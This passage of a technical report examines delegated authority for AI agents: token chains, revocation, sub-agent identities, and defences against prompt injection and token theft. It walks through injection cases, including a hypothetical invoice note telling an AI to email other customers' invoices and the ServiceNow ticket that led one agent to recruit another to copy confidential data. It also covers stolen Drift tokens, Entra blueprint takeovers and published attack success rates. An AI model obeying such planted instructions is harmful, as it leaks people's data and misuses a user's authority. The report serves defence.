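| ID-JAG | Turns an employer's statement about a user into access to another application | Working-group draft, June 2026 |
| Transaction Tokens for Agents | Carries the user and the agent through one company's services | Internet-Draft, March 2026 |
| Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0 | Adds a signed record for each hop | First version, June 2026; expires 8 December 2026 |
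| Reece | States the problem and the requirements | Third version, August 2026; expires 4 March 2027 |

The tracking agent must also decide whether to deal with the drafting agent at all. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for sending tasks between agents, lets an agent describe itself in a "card", but Prakash notes that nothing in the card proves the identity it declares. SAGA, a research system that Zhou and Zhang describe, separates permission to contact an agent from authorization of the requests that follow. The freight company could therefore let any customer's agent open a conversation and still check Alice's entitlement before each lookup.

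### Revoking a chain

Every extra hop can extend the time that access survives. Suppose Alice revokes access at 18:10, just after the assistant receives a 60-minute token. The authorization server stops accepting her own token but still exchanges any agent's token that hasn't expired. The drafting agent can exchange the assistant's token at 19:09 for one that lasts until 20:09. The tracking agent can do the same at 20:08 and keep its access until 21:08, almost three hours after Alice withdrew her permission. With n agents and tokens of lifetime L:

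longest survival ≈ n × L

The expiry cap described earlier, which PCM also enforces, would end all access by 19:10 however many agents join.

The delegation-chain draft treats every token derived from a revoked hop as invalid, but a service has to find out about the revocation. The draft accepts any of three methods, one of which is to use tokens that last 5 to 15 minutes. An invalid token can therefore still work for up to 15 minutes. *AgentCap* (2026) is stricter because, although agents narrow their own credentials, the verifier checks every hop for revocation on each use and never relies on an earlier result.

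Such checks are harder between companies. If the freight company has to ask Alice's employer about each lookup, lookups fail whenever the employer's server is down, and the employer learns every time the tracking agent uses its access. Reece would have the freight company keep a signed revocation list and refuse requests once the list is too old. The older the list is allowed to get, the more lookups can go through after Alice revokes the agent's access. If the agent makes 10 lookups a minute, the company refreshes its list every five minutes, and a revocation takes another minute to reach the company, up to 60 lookups can go through.

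Shared agents complicate matters further. Suppose Ben's assistant also uses the drafting agent. If Alice's assistant withdraws its delegation, shutting down the drafting agent and everything below it would interrupt Ben's work. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, model delegations as a graph G and define which agents should lose authority when someone withdraws a single delegation e:

T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

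Here reach(G) is the set of agents connected to a trusted starting point by an unbroken path of delegations, and the backslash means "without". An agent loses its authority only if every path to it used e. The drafting agent would keep running for Ben, but an agent engaged only by Alice's assistant would stop, even if it ran at another company.

The VERA team replayed 25 combinations of workflow and input from LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 320 withdrawals that left an agent with another delegator, VERA kept the agent active every time, while revoking the whole branch stopped it every time. Revocation limited to one organisation's agents failed in all 880 cases where an agent in another organisation should also have lost authority. These results mostly follow from the definitions. A more informative finding is that 13 of the 25 combinations contained a shared agent, although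 the team designed those workflows itself.

If both assistants withdraw their delegations at the same time and the software checks each withdrawal separately, it stops nothing, because each check counts the other delegation as still in force. In about 21% of the batches sampled in tests on random graphs, this method missed at least one agent it should have stopped.

VERA's rule could fail for on-behalf-of delegation because the fields it lists for each delegation include the two agents, the resource and the action, but not the person. If Alice and Ben may both read an invoice, Ben's delegation would count as an alternative path, and the drafting agent could keep reading the invoice for the task Alice cancelled. A company that adopts the rule should apply it separately to each person's grant. VERA also doesn't send revocation notices, and the delegation-chain draft doesn't yet cover chains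 that split and rejoin, which it leaves to a later version.

### An agent whose work nobody can check

Even a perfect chain of tokens shows only that the tracking agent was allowed to look up three shipments, not that the drafting agent had a good reason to ask for them.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proves a related result about checking agents' work by running it again. In a chain v₀ → v₁ → … → vₙ that starts with a person, v₀, verification may succeed only as far as agent k. Nobody can then verify that any later agent's output came from a legitimate computation that began with v₀, even if each later agent passes its own check. Re-running the tracking agent would prove that it handled the request correctly, but if nobody can reproduce the drafting agent's work, the request itself and everything built on it may be wrong.

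The theorem is about computation rather than permission, so a token's signatures would still be valid even if the drafting agent couldn't be verified. It does explain why attenuation matters more as a chain gets longer. The freight company can't check why the drafting agent made the request, but it can check that the three shipments are among the 12 that the grant covers.

### Whether a short-lived sub-agent needs an identity

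The drafting agent might start 12 sub-agents, one for each email, and shut them down a minute later. Registering each one like a new employee would make little sense, but if all 12 use the drafting agent's token, the company can't stop one without stopping the others.

In AIP, the parent generates a new key pair for the sub-agent, whose public key serves as its identity. The parent then signs a narrow delegation that expires within minutes. Nobody has to register the sub-agent, and its identity is useless once the delegation expires. Such short-lived identities are harder to use under the delegation-chain draft, which is designed for identifiers that a service can look up through an identity provider. The draft's recommended limit of five hops and AIP's default of three restrict only the depth of a chain, so an agent could start 1,000 sub-agents at the same level without exceeding either.

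Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that two IETF working groups discussed a similar question at a meeting in San Francisco. OAuth's client identifiers have never clearly distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it. She asks what a service needs to know about a sub-agent, and points out that a service can sometimes establish an agent's authority without learning which person granted it. Identifiers could also reduce privacy by letting different services link one person's activities.

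A sub-agent should have its own identity if it has its own credential, can reach something its siblings can't, or can keep running after its parent stops, because someone may then need to restrict or revoke it separately. If it is only another call to the model inside the same program, with access to the same secrets, a run number in the parent's log is enough. A separate name in the token would wrongly suggest that the two are separated. Of the 12 sub-agents, one that receives a token for a single invoice should get a key, while one that receives only text and returns a draft needs no credential.

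### Checking the chain

These tests need all three agents running, and preferably a test account at the freight company:

- Decode the token at every hop. Alice should remain the subject, the agent making the request should be the outermost actor, and the earlier agents should appear in the right order, including after the chain enters the freight company.
- Have the drafting agent request a thirteenth invoice, the right to send mail, and an expiry time later than the assistant's. Test each one separately. All three requests should fail.
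- Give two sub-agents the full limit of 12 reminders each and count the emails. There should be 12 in total.
- If the company uses macaroons, try to create a wider token with the key that a service uses for checking. It will work, so the tester should list everyone who has that key.
- Suspend the assistant while the other two agents are busy, and record when each makes its last successful call.
- Let Alice's and Ben's assistants share the drafting agent, then revoke Alice's delegation. Her task should stop and Ben's should continue. Repeat the test with both revoked at once.
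- Send the freight company a grant from a company it doesn't know, then one in which an intermediary has replaced Alice with Ben. It should refuse both.
- Cut off the freight company's revocation updates. Once its list passes the permitted age, lookups should stop.

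## Attacks that steer an agent holding a user's authority

Suppose a customer has typed an instruction into the note on invoice 3057, one of Alice's 12, telling any AI program that reads it to gather other customers' invoices and email them to an outside address. The assistant reads the note while preparing the reminder and follows the instruction. If the assistant has general permission to read invoices and send mail, the invoice database receives a request for invoices that Alice may read, with a valid token that identifies her and the assistant. The mail system also receives a valid token. Both requests are within the permissions granted, so both services accept them and record the assistant as acting for Alice.

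The token shows that Alice authorized the assistant, but not that a particular request came from her. Prompt injection therefore makes the assistant a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The customer has no right to the other invoices, so he gets the assistant to use Alice's authority to access them.

Engineers could fix the compiler because an ordinary program can track who supplied each file name. Language models are harder to fix. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers stop SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model receives instructions and data as one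 sequence and predicts what comes next. David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will remove the risk completely. He advises assuming that an attacker whose text reaches the model can use every tool the model can call.

Zhou and Zhang distinguish between information that helps an agent make a choice and permission to make it. The assistant can use a customer directory to find where to send a reminder that Alice has authorized. But a customer's note asking for a copy to go to somebody else is a request for new authority, which the customer can't grant.

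### The ServiceNow ticket that recruited a second agent

In 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni demonstrated such an attack in ServiceNow, which companies use to handle support tickets and other internal requests. Its Now Assist feature adds AI agents. Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. One read and summarised tickets, and the other could read, create and update records.

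He then created a user who could open tickets but not read anyone else's. From that account he filed a ticket whose description contained instructions for an agent. He wrote that the agent had to copy a confidential ticket's contents into this one to do its task, and suggested that it find other agents if it couldn't do so alone. When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, ServiceNow's software brought in the record-management agent to do the copying. The low-privileged user could then read the confidential text in his own ticket.

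ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was enabled throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email data out of the system. He calls the attack "second-order" because the injected text sits in a record until an agent reads it for someone with greater rights.

By default, Now Assist agents run with the rights of the user who started the interaction, not those of whoever wrote the text. This is normally a good rule for delegation, but here it meant that the agents followed the low-privileged user's instructions with the administrator's rights. A token that correctly listed both agents would have improved the log but not prevented the leak.

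Three default settings allowed one agent to recruit the other:

- The default language model supported agent discovery, as did the Azure OpenAI alternative.
- Agents deployed to the same channel joined the same team automatically.
- Each agent became discoverable when someone published it.

ServiceNow told Costello that this behaviour was intended and, according to The Hacker News, then updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. The reply is accurate in a narrow sense, because the agents followed their settings and the administrator had access to both tickets. But it leaves each customer to find and change defaults that, according to AppOmni, many administrators don't know about.

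AppOmni recommends supervised mode, in which a person reviews each action, for tools that change records or send email. It also advises companies not to turn on a setting, off by default, that makes all of an agent's tools run without review if any one of them does. It recommends dividing agents into teams by task, so that an agent that reads tickets can't recruit one that edits records, and monitoring agents for actions unrelated to the original request, for which it sells a product. Separate teams seem like the best place to start because they work even when nobody is watching the agents, though an attacker can still misuse any tool within a team.

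### A coding assistant that exposed its user's keys

Inherited access can also expose data without anyone misleading the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, works on a developer's computer and can reach credentials there. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a flaw in how Claude Code loaded projects (CVE-2026-21852 in the US National Vulnerability Database). A malicious project could send out data, including the developer's Anthropic API keys, before she had confirmed that she trusted it. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.0.65.

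The fault was in the software around the model, so the keys would have been exposed even if the model had resisted every injection. With browser agents, the model itself has been vulnerable to injection. Fortune (2025) reports that soon after OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Atlas browser, researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate the browser's agent.

### How often injections succeed

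Attack success rates published in 2026 range from 0% to 99%, largely because the tests differ in who attacks, how many tries the attacker gets and what counts as a success.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply. For example, one fake marketing email got an assistant to mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the preceding conversation and knew which action they had to cause, which would give them an advantage over a customer writing an invoice note.

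Attack success rates for the same model can differ widely between environments. In a browser test by Anthropic, an automated attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that in coding environments, the rate for Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 63.0% after 100.

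Newer models resist prompt injection better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, using Anthropic's own software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to the company's automated attacker rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query, so about one query in 480 still succeeds.

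Automated attackers are improving too. On a copy of the competition, OpenAI found that its attacking model could break GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while people did so in 13%. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind used 16 cooperating agents to search for attacks in 100 simulated tasks. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacking model and up to 320 tries per task, the agents succeeded against Argon itself in 34 tasks and against each of six other models in at least 90. The researchers had switched off the defences outside the models. When weaker models attacked, Argon resisted in nearly every task for the first 150 tries, so a good score against older attackers may not hold against newer ones.

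Attacks can succeed much more often in less familiar settings. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested GPT-6-generation models, including Astra, that controlled a robot arm. Instructions hidden in emails, vendor updates and driver outputs succeeded 81.8% to 90.9% of the time. Those percentages match 9 and 10 successes out of 11, so the samples may have been small. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of mostly smaller models, found an average attack success rate of 19.6%. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 8.4%, but its task completion fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack, so an injection can evidently disrupt the work even when it fails to redirect the agent.

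| Test | Model | How the test counts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Claude Opus 4.5 | Per attempt | 0.5% |
| Public competition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Per attempt | 8.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | Within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | Within 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| OpenAI's automated attacker | GPT-6 Astra | Per query | 0.21% |
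| Google DeepMind's agent swarm | Gemini 4 Argon | Within 320 queries | 34% |
| Google DeepMind's agent swarm | Kimi K3 | Within 320 queries | 99% |
| Robot arm | GPT-6-generation models | Per test | 82–91% |

Kurakin and colleagues' test is probably the most relevant to Alice. Its attackers tried to cause harmless but unrelated actions, so a model couldn't resist just by recognising dangerous ones. Reading one more invoice would look just as harmless. The customer won't get 320 tries with feedback on each, but he may be able to practise on the same model elsewhere, so the company should plan for an attack to succeed occasionally.

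### Narrower grants

Even if the assistant tried to follow the instruction on invoice 3057, it would fail under the grant for 12 reminders described earlier, because the reminder service sends only a fixed template to addresses on file.

This works only if the limits reach the service that enforces them. Zhou and Zhang describe a system that correctly records the approved recipient and content, then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service accepts the credential and has no way to recover the missing limits. The condition a company needs to check is:

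actions the credentials and checks allow ⊆ actions Alice approved

Even then, a note could still get the assistant to skip some or all of the reminders.

Zhou and Zhang argue that limiting access should begin with the choice of plan, since different plans for the same task may require different permissions. To send a standard reminder, the assistant needs the customer, amount and due date, but not the note. If the database returns only those fields, the hidden instruction never reaches the model. This takes little effort and is very effective, but it doesn't help when the assistant has to read customers' notes to check for disputes.

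### Confirmation for consequential actions

In supervised mode, the ServiceNow administrator could have noticed that summarising one ticket involved copying another. AppOmni expects this supervision to reduce the risk drastically, but gives no measurement.

The approval screen has to show the action itself rather than the agent's account of it. Dziemian and colleagues counted most attacks as successful only if the agent's reply to the user looked innocent, and thousands met that condition. The operation-level approval described earlier does show the action, because ordinary code displays the exact recipients and text.

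A company also has to decide which actions need the user's confirmation. Few companies would require it before the assistant marks an email as read, but that was the harmful action in the contract-deadline example. If the assistant skips a reminder, there may be no action to confirm. The reminder service could cover this case by telling Alice which of the 12 reminders it hasn't sent.

Asking about everything also burdens the user. Rashidi cites a review of 290 misuse reports from 13 agent frameworks, which found that users often had to choose between unrestricted file access and constant approval requests. The review proposed holding changes in a staging area where people can inspect and undo them. Alice can't take back a sent email, but the service could hold all 12 until she has looked at them together. The emails would then have to go out before she goes home or wait until morning.

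### Keeping untrusted text away from tool decisions

When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, according to a rule David C passes on from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, the agent in the ServiceNow case would have lost access to the confidential ticket as soon as it read the attacker's ticket. Narisetty and colleagues relate this approach to Biba's integrity model, a much older security rule under which a program that reads less trusted data may no longer authorize more trusted actions.

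The rule would stop Alice's work if it were applied to a single assistant. Customers have no right to send mail for her company, so the assistant couldn't send any reminders after reading a customer's note. The assistant needs one component to read the notes and another to decide what to do.

CaMeL, a design from Google and ETH Zurich, separates the user's request from the data the agent reads. For the reminders, a planning model would see Alice's request but none of the notes, and would write a short program to find the overdue invoices, check each note for a dispute, and send a reminder if there is none. A second model, without tools, would read the notes and return the answers. An interpreter would run the program, track where each value came from, and check the company's policy before every tool call. If an email address came from a customer's note, the interpreter could refuse to send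 a reminder to that address.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens (the units of text a model processes) and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. That seems acceptable for reminders. The larger obstacle is that a company has to rewrite its agent to use CaMeL, which a ServiceNow customer can't easily do.

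Even with separation, the notes can be false. For example, the second model could report a dispute that doesn't exist. The CaMeL paper also identifies side channels, through which a program can reveal information indirectly. If the assistant emailed a supplier only when a confidential field contained "bankrupt", the supplier could infer the field's contents from receiving the email, even if the email didn't mention them.

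Several later systems extend the approach. Fides labels data by confidentiality and trustworthiness as the agent works, though Narisetty and colleagues warn that its deployed form treats data as "trusted" if someone forgets to label it. LLMbda provides machine-checked proofs about how protected inputs can affect visible outputs within its formal model. multi-CaMeL keeps instructions and retrieved data in separate channels when one agent calls another, so text from a ticket would not reach the second agent as an instruction. All of these systems depend on correctly labelling where data came from. If Alice pastes a customer's email into her own request, the system will treat the customer's words as hers.

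### Policy enforced outside the model

Progent leaves the agent as it is and checks each tool call and its arguments against rules. A rule might let the agent read the 12 listed invoices and send mail only to addresses on file. Companies can run Progent as a proxy between the agent and its tools, which makes it easier to add to an existing product than CaMeL.

Narisetty and colleagues report that Progent cut the rate of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another benchmark. Their comparison includes no task-completion figure for Progent, so it is hard to compare how much work is lost under the two designs. Task completion matters because a policy that refused every call would stop every attack.

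Those tests used attacks that existed before the defence did. Earlier defences, which tried to detect malicious text or train models to ignore it, had also scored well on such tests. Researchers then adapted their attacks to 12 of those defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Narisetty and colleagues therefore tested Progent again, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2% over three runs, and an attack written specifically for Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but they tried only one attack template on a weak model and did not test stronger, optimized attacks.

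Rashidi reports an even larger fall, from 74.6% to zero, for the Open Agent Passport, which checks actions before they run. That result required a strict policy and assumed that nobody had compromised the checking software. Policies in everyday use may be far weaker. In a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, 69.0% to 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass. A list of permitted actions is safer because anything its author didn't think of stays blocked.

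A rule can't distinguish a permitted action that Alice wants from the same action prompted by a customer. Someone also has to write the rules correctly. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism he reviewed assumes the policy's author is honest, and that none addresses mistakes in the policy. Progent can use a language model to write its policies, and that model, like one that fills in a grant, should never receive the customers' notes.

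### Reading the note on invoice 3057 safely

If the reminders don't require the notes, the company should leave the notes out. But if Alice wants the assistant to hold back reminders for disputed invoices, the company can combine the other defences.

The assistant fixes its plan before anything reads a note. A separate model without tools then reads each note in its own session, so the text on invoice 3057 can't affect the answers for the other 11. Ordinary code accepts only three answers: "no dispute", "possible dispute" or "unclear". If the answer is "no dispute", the reminder service sends the approved template to the address on file. It puts the other invoices on a list for Alice to check in the morning.

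The customer's instruction to email other invoices now reaches a model that can't retrieve or send anything. He might still get it to return "possible dispute" and delay his own reminder by a night, much as he could by lying to a clerk. Zhou and Zhang point out that even a yes-or-no answer can control an important decision, so the company has to limit what each answer can cause. "Possible dispute" may delay an email, but it must never cancel a debt. The model could also misread a note from a customer with a genuine dispute and let the reminder go out, and no permission check would catch that error.

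The company should also send an alert when a service refuses a call. David C expects attackers to need several tries and recommends watching for failed tool calls. If the assistant tries to email an outside address after reading invoice 3057, somebody should look at that note even though the email was never sent.

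## Attacks that steal or forge the delegation

Keeping customers' notes away from the assistant's tools does not protect Alice if somebody else can impersonate her or use the assistant's token. The attacks below don't require misleading a model. The attacker breaks the link between the person, the agent and the token, so services accept his requests as genuine.

### An outsider whom ServiceNow treated as an administrator

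Costello, who demonstrated the ticket attack on ServiceNow, also found a flaw there that AppOmni calls BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420). Unlike the ticket attack, exploiting it required no account, only the email address of someone at the target company.

ServiceNow lets chat programs such as Slack pass employees' messages to its own assistant. The chat program proves its identity with a fixed secret, and ServiceNow then links the person chatting to a ServiceNow account. When ServiceNow added connections of this kind for AI agents, it gave every customer's system the same secret, so anyone who learned it could use it on any of those systems. The linking step required only an email address, with no password or second factor. An outsider with the secret could give an administrator's address, and ServiceNow would treat the outsider's messages as the administrator's.

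Costello thought the impersonation fairly harmless by itself, partly because replies went to an address the attacker didn't control. The agents made it serious because an attacker could start any active agent that the impersonated user's permissions covered, even one the company had never deployed to a chat channel. One agent that ServiceNow supplied to all customers could create records in any table, and Costello used it to create an account with the administrator role.

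The agent's tool was in supervised mode, so it asked for confirmation before creating each record. The attacker couldn't see the question, but he could still answer yes because ServiceNow treated him as the administrator. Supervision protects a user from a misled agent, but it can't stop an impostor who controls the conversation where approval is given. A passkey on the administrator's own device would have stopped the attacker.

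AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. A week later, ServiceNow replaced the secret, removed the agent and updated most of the systems it hosts. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and reports that ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone had exploited it before the fix. Companies that host ServiceNow themselves had to update both Now Assist AI Agents (to 5.1.18 or 5.2.19) and the Virtual Agent API (to 3.15.2 or 4.0.4). AppOmni lists Now Assist AI Agents as affected from version 5.0.24, while MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the official record, starts at 5.0.26. Companies with a version in between should still install the update.

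AppOmni warns that a company's own integrations could repeat the mistake. It mainly recommends requiring a second factor whenever someone links an account. This involves both changing the setting and making sure the script that creates the link carries out the check. The check happens only at linking, so if someone later takes over Alice's Slack account, the existing link may still identify the attacker as Alice. Risky actions therefore need fresh proof of identity.

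AppOmni also advises companies to switch off agents that nobody uses. ServiceNow can list those that have been idle for more than 90 days.

### The Salesloft Drift tokens

In the Salesloft Drift breach, mentioned earlier, thieves used genuine grants that gave Drift's AI chat tool access to companies' Salesforce data. The Hacker News (2025) reports Salesloft's explanation that the attackers had access to its GitHub account for months, then entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and obtained the tokens there. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's report on the theft, supply most of the later dates:

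| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | Attackers have access to Salesloft's GitHub account |
| 8 August | Earliest known use of the tokens against Salesforce customers |
| 9 August | Attackers use other Drift tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 18 August | The Salesforce thefts continue until at least this date |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all active Drift tokens |
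| 28 August | Google warns that every token stored in or connected to Drift may be compromised |

The attackers used the Salesforce tokens for at least ten days, and the tokens were revoked 12 days after their first known use. Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected, according to The Hacker News. The true number is probably between the two, since some victims may not have come forward and some of the 700 may have lost nothing.

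Salesloft and Salesforce had to revoke refresh tokens as well as access tokens, because the thieves could otherwise have kept using the refresh tokens to get new access tokens. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace, and Google disabled Drift's connection to Workspace.

Revoking Drift's token did not fully protect customers, because the attackers searched the stolen data for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. If an employee had pasted an AWS key into a support case, for example, that key would still work. Larsen and colleagues told customers to search their Salesforce records for secrets, replace any they found, and check every other service connected to Drift. The logs were still available, although the attackers had deleted their query jobs.

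### Binding a token to a key

Anyone who had Drift's tokens could use them. DPoP ("demonstrating proof of possession"), an OAuth extension published in 2023 as RFC 9449, ties a token to a cryptographic key.

The assistant creates a key pair and keeps the private key. When it requests a token, it sends the public key with a short proof signed by the private one. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token:

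```
"cnf": { "jkt": "<fingerprint of the assistant's public key>" }
```

For each call to the invoice database, the assistant signs a new proof:

```
"htm": "GET"
"htu": "<address of invoice 3057>"
"iat": 1791367320
"jti": "<one-time ID>"
"ath": "<hash of the access token>"
```

These fields give the type of request, the address, the time, an ID for this proof and a hash of the token. The database checks the signature, compares the key with the fingerprint in the token, and compares the other fields with the request. A thief who finds the token in a log can't sign a proof. If he copies a proof too, it works only for the same type of request to the same address, and only briefly. A database that stores the IDs will reject the copy.

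DPoP gives much less protection if the thief can also reach the private key. The Drift attackers were inside the environment that held the tokens, so they could probably have taken a key stored in a file beside the tokens. If Drift had used a key service that signs proofs but never releases the key, the attackers would have needed Drift's own systems for every proof. They could still have stolen data, but Drift might have noticed the signing requests and could have blocked them.

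When an agent authenticates with its own secret, DPoP relies on that secret to protect the refresh token instead of binding the token to the agent's key. A thief with both the secret and the refresh token could obtain new access tokens bound to his own key.

The service also has to require the DPoP proof, because a database that accepts the token without one gets no protection from DPoP. The proof doesn't cover the body of a request, such as the text of an email. And DPoP can't stop an impostor who logs in as Alice, because the authorization server will bind her token to his key.

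For services that don't support DPoP, a company can restrict a token to the agent's network addresses. Google listed the attackers' addresses, which were exit points of Tor, an anonymising network, and servers at DigitalOcean and AWS. Salesforce would have refused calls from those addresses if it had accepted each customer's Drift token only from Drift's own servers. A rule that allowed all of AWS would have accepted calls from at least one of them.

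### One blueprint behind 250 agents

In Entra Agent ID, a blueprint holds the credentials for all its agents, so a thief may not need to steal each agent's token separately. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) gives a limit of 250 agents per blueprint in each tenant (an organisation's own Entra directory). One blueprint can also serve agents in several tenants. Anyone who can add a credential to the blueprint can log in as any of its agents, and Red Canary, another security company, reached the same conclusion.

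A thief needs only a stolen blueprint credential to act as an agent under the agent's own permissions. To act for Alice, the thief also needs the token she obtained when she signed in. This is a good reason to follow Compass Security's advice and prefer delegated permissions to ones the agent holds itself.

Compass ran about 460 tests of who could change blueprints, agents and the objects that connect them, and 60 attempts succeeded. A blueprint's owner could do everything Compass tried on the blueprint itself, as could anyone with the Agent ID Administrator or AI Administrator role. Owners may be the weakest point, because a company could easily make a junior developer the owner of a blueprint they built. In a demonstration, Compass used an owner's account to add a credential to the blueprint and log in as one of its agents. That agent was allowed to assign roles, so Compass used it to make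 the owner a Global Administrator.

The agent couldn't hold that role itself but could give it to someone else. When Compass tried to assign 1,041 permissions to agents, Microsoft blocked 97. The ones it allowed included six in Microsoft Graph that Compass considers dangerous. Compass spent only about two weeks on the research. It didn't consider Conditional Access, the Entra feature that restricts logins by device, location and other conditions, so a well-configured company may be harder to attack.

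Datadog Security Labs staged an attack that spread from a parent company to its subsidiary. The attacker controlled an Agent ID Administrator's account at the parent company and added a credential to a blueprint that had no agents in the parent's tenant. The subsidiary had created one agent from that blueprint to help employees locked out of their accounts. The attacker logged in as that agent, issued a temporary password for the subsidiary's Global Administrator and took over the subsidiary's tenant. The subsidiary's security team could not have seen the new credential, because the attacker added it in the parent's tenant.

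### The Agent ID Administrator flaw

Until April 2026, the Agent ID Administrator role was more powerful than Microsoft intended. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* describes how someone with only this role could become the owner of almost any application's identity in the tenant, add a credential and log in as that application, even if it had nothing to do with AI. Entra's agent identities are a special kind of application identity, and Silverfort thinks Microsoft failed to limit the role's permissions to that kind.

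Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March 2026. Microsoft confirmed it on 26 March and finished rolling out a fix on 9 April. Silverfort published its findings on 23 April, according to SC Media's *Microsoft patches Entra ID bug that let AI agents escalate privileges*. Few of Silverfort's customers were using the role yet, which probably limited the exposure, but about 99% of their tenants had at least one application with powerful permissions that an attacker could target.

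The fix prevents holders of the role from changing the owners of ordinary applications. Role holders still control every blueprint in their tenant, as Microsoft intends. Datadog's staged attack in May, after the fix, relied on that control.

Like Microsoft, Datadog advises against client secrets for blueprints. It recommends certificates or federated credentials. With a federated credential, the blueprint relies on a login from another trusted system and has no secret to store. Both options make the existing credential harder to steal, but an attacker with the right role can still add a new one. A company that uses blueprints therefore also has to limit who holds these roles, review the blueprints' owners, and send an alert whenever anyone adds a credential to a blueprint. Entra logs that event under the same name as a new credential on an ordinary application, so the alert has to check which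 kind of object changed.

None of this protects a company that uses another organisation's blueprint, because the publisher controls the credentials. According to Datadog Security Labs, the company can see in its sign-in logs that the blueprint has used a secret, but not that an attacker has added one and not yet used it. It is safer to create an equivalent blueprint in the company's own tenant. Companies shouldn't count on Microsoft's automatic detection of risky agents either, because in July 2026 Microsoft's documentation still described all of those detections as offline.

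### Why MCP servers must not forward tokens

Suppose the assistant reaches the invoice database through an MCP server. The quickest way to build the server is to have it forward the assistant's token unchanged to the database. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls this token passthrough, and the protocol forbids it. Passthrough usually works only if one of the two services accepts a token issued for the other.

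If the database accepts the MCP server's tokens, the assistant can bypass the server and any limits it enforces, such as a maximum number of calls. Someone with a stolen token can extract data through a server that doesn't check it. The database's log may also attribute the request to a source other than the MCP server that sent it, which makes an incident harder to investigate.

The MCP server should instead check that the token was issued for it, then obtain a separate token for the database, for example through a token exchange that keeps Alice as the subject. If the database required DPoP, it would refuse a forwarded token, because the MCP server can't create a new proof without the assistant's private key, and the assistant's existing proof contains the MCP server's address.

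*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes the current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, dated 28 July 2026, as a decisive tightening of security. A client must identify the server it wants to use, in the "resource" field, when it requests authorization and again when it requests a token (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The server must check that each token was issued for it. WorkOS (2026), which sells login services, notes that developers still widely omit both steps, although the "resource" field has been compulsory since June 2025. Authorization as a whole remains optional in MCP.

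If the authorization server doesn't support the "resource" field and ignores it, the token may have the wrong audience, and a strict MCP server will reject it. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) cites a project in which a mismatched claim caused legitimate requests to fail. A developer under pressure might fix such an error by turning off the check. The taxonomy also lists servers that forward tokens without verifying them properly.

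A server can follow all these rules and still lose track of which requests it makes on Alice's behalf. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026) points out that the specification doesn't cover agents' identities, delegation or audit. Even a server that makes all its database calls through one shared account complies with the ban on passthrough.

### Consent given to one client and used by another

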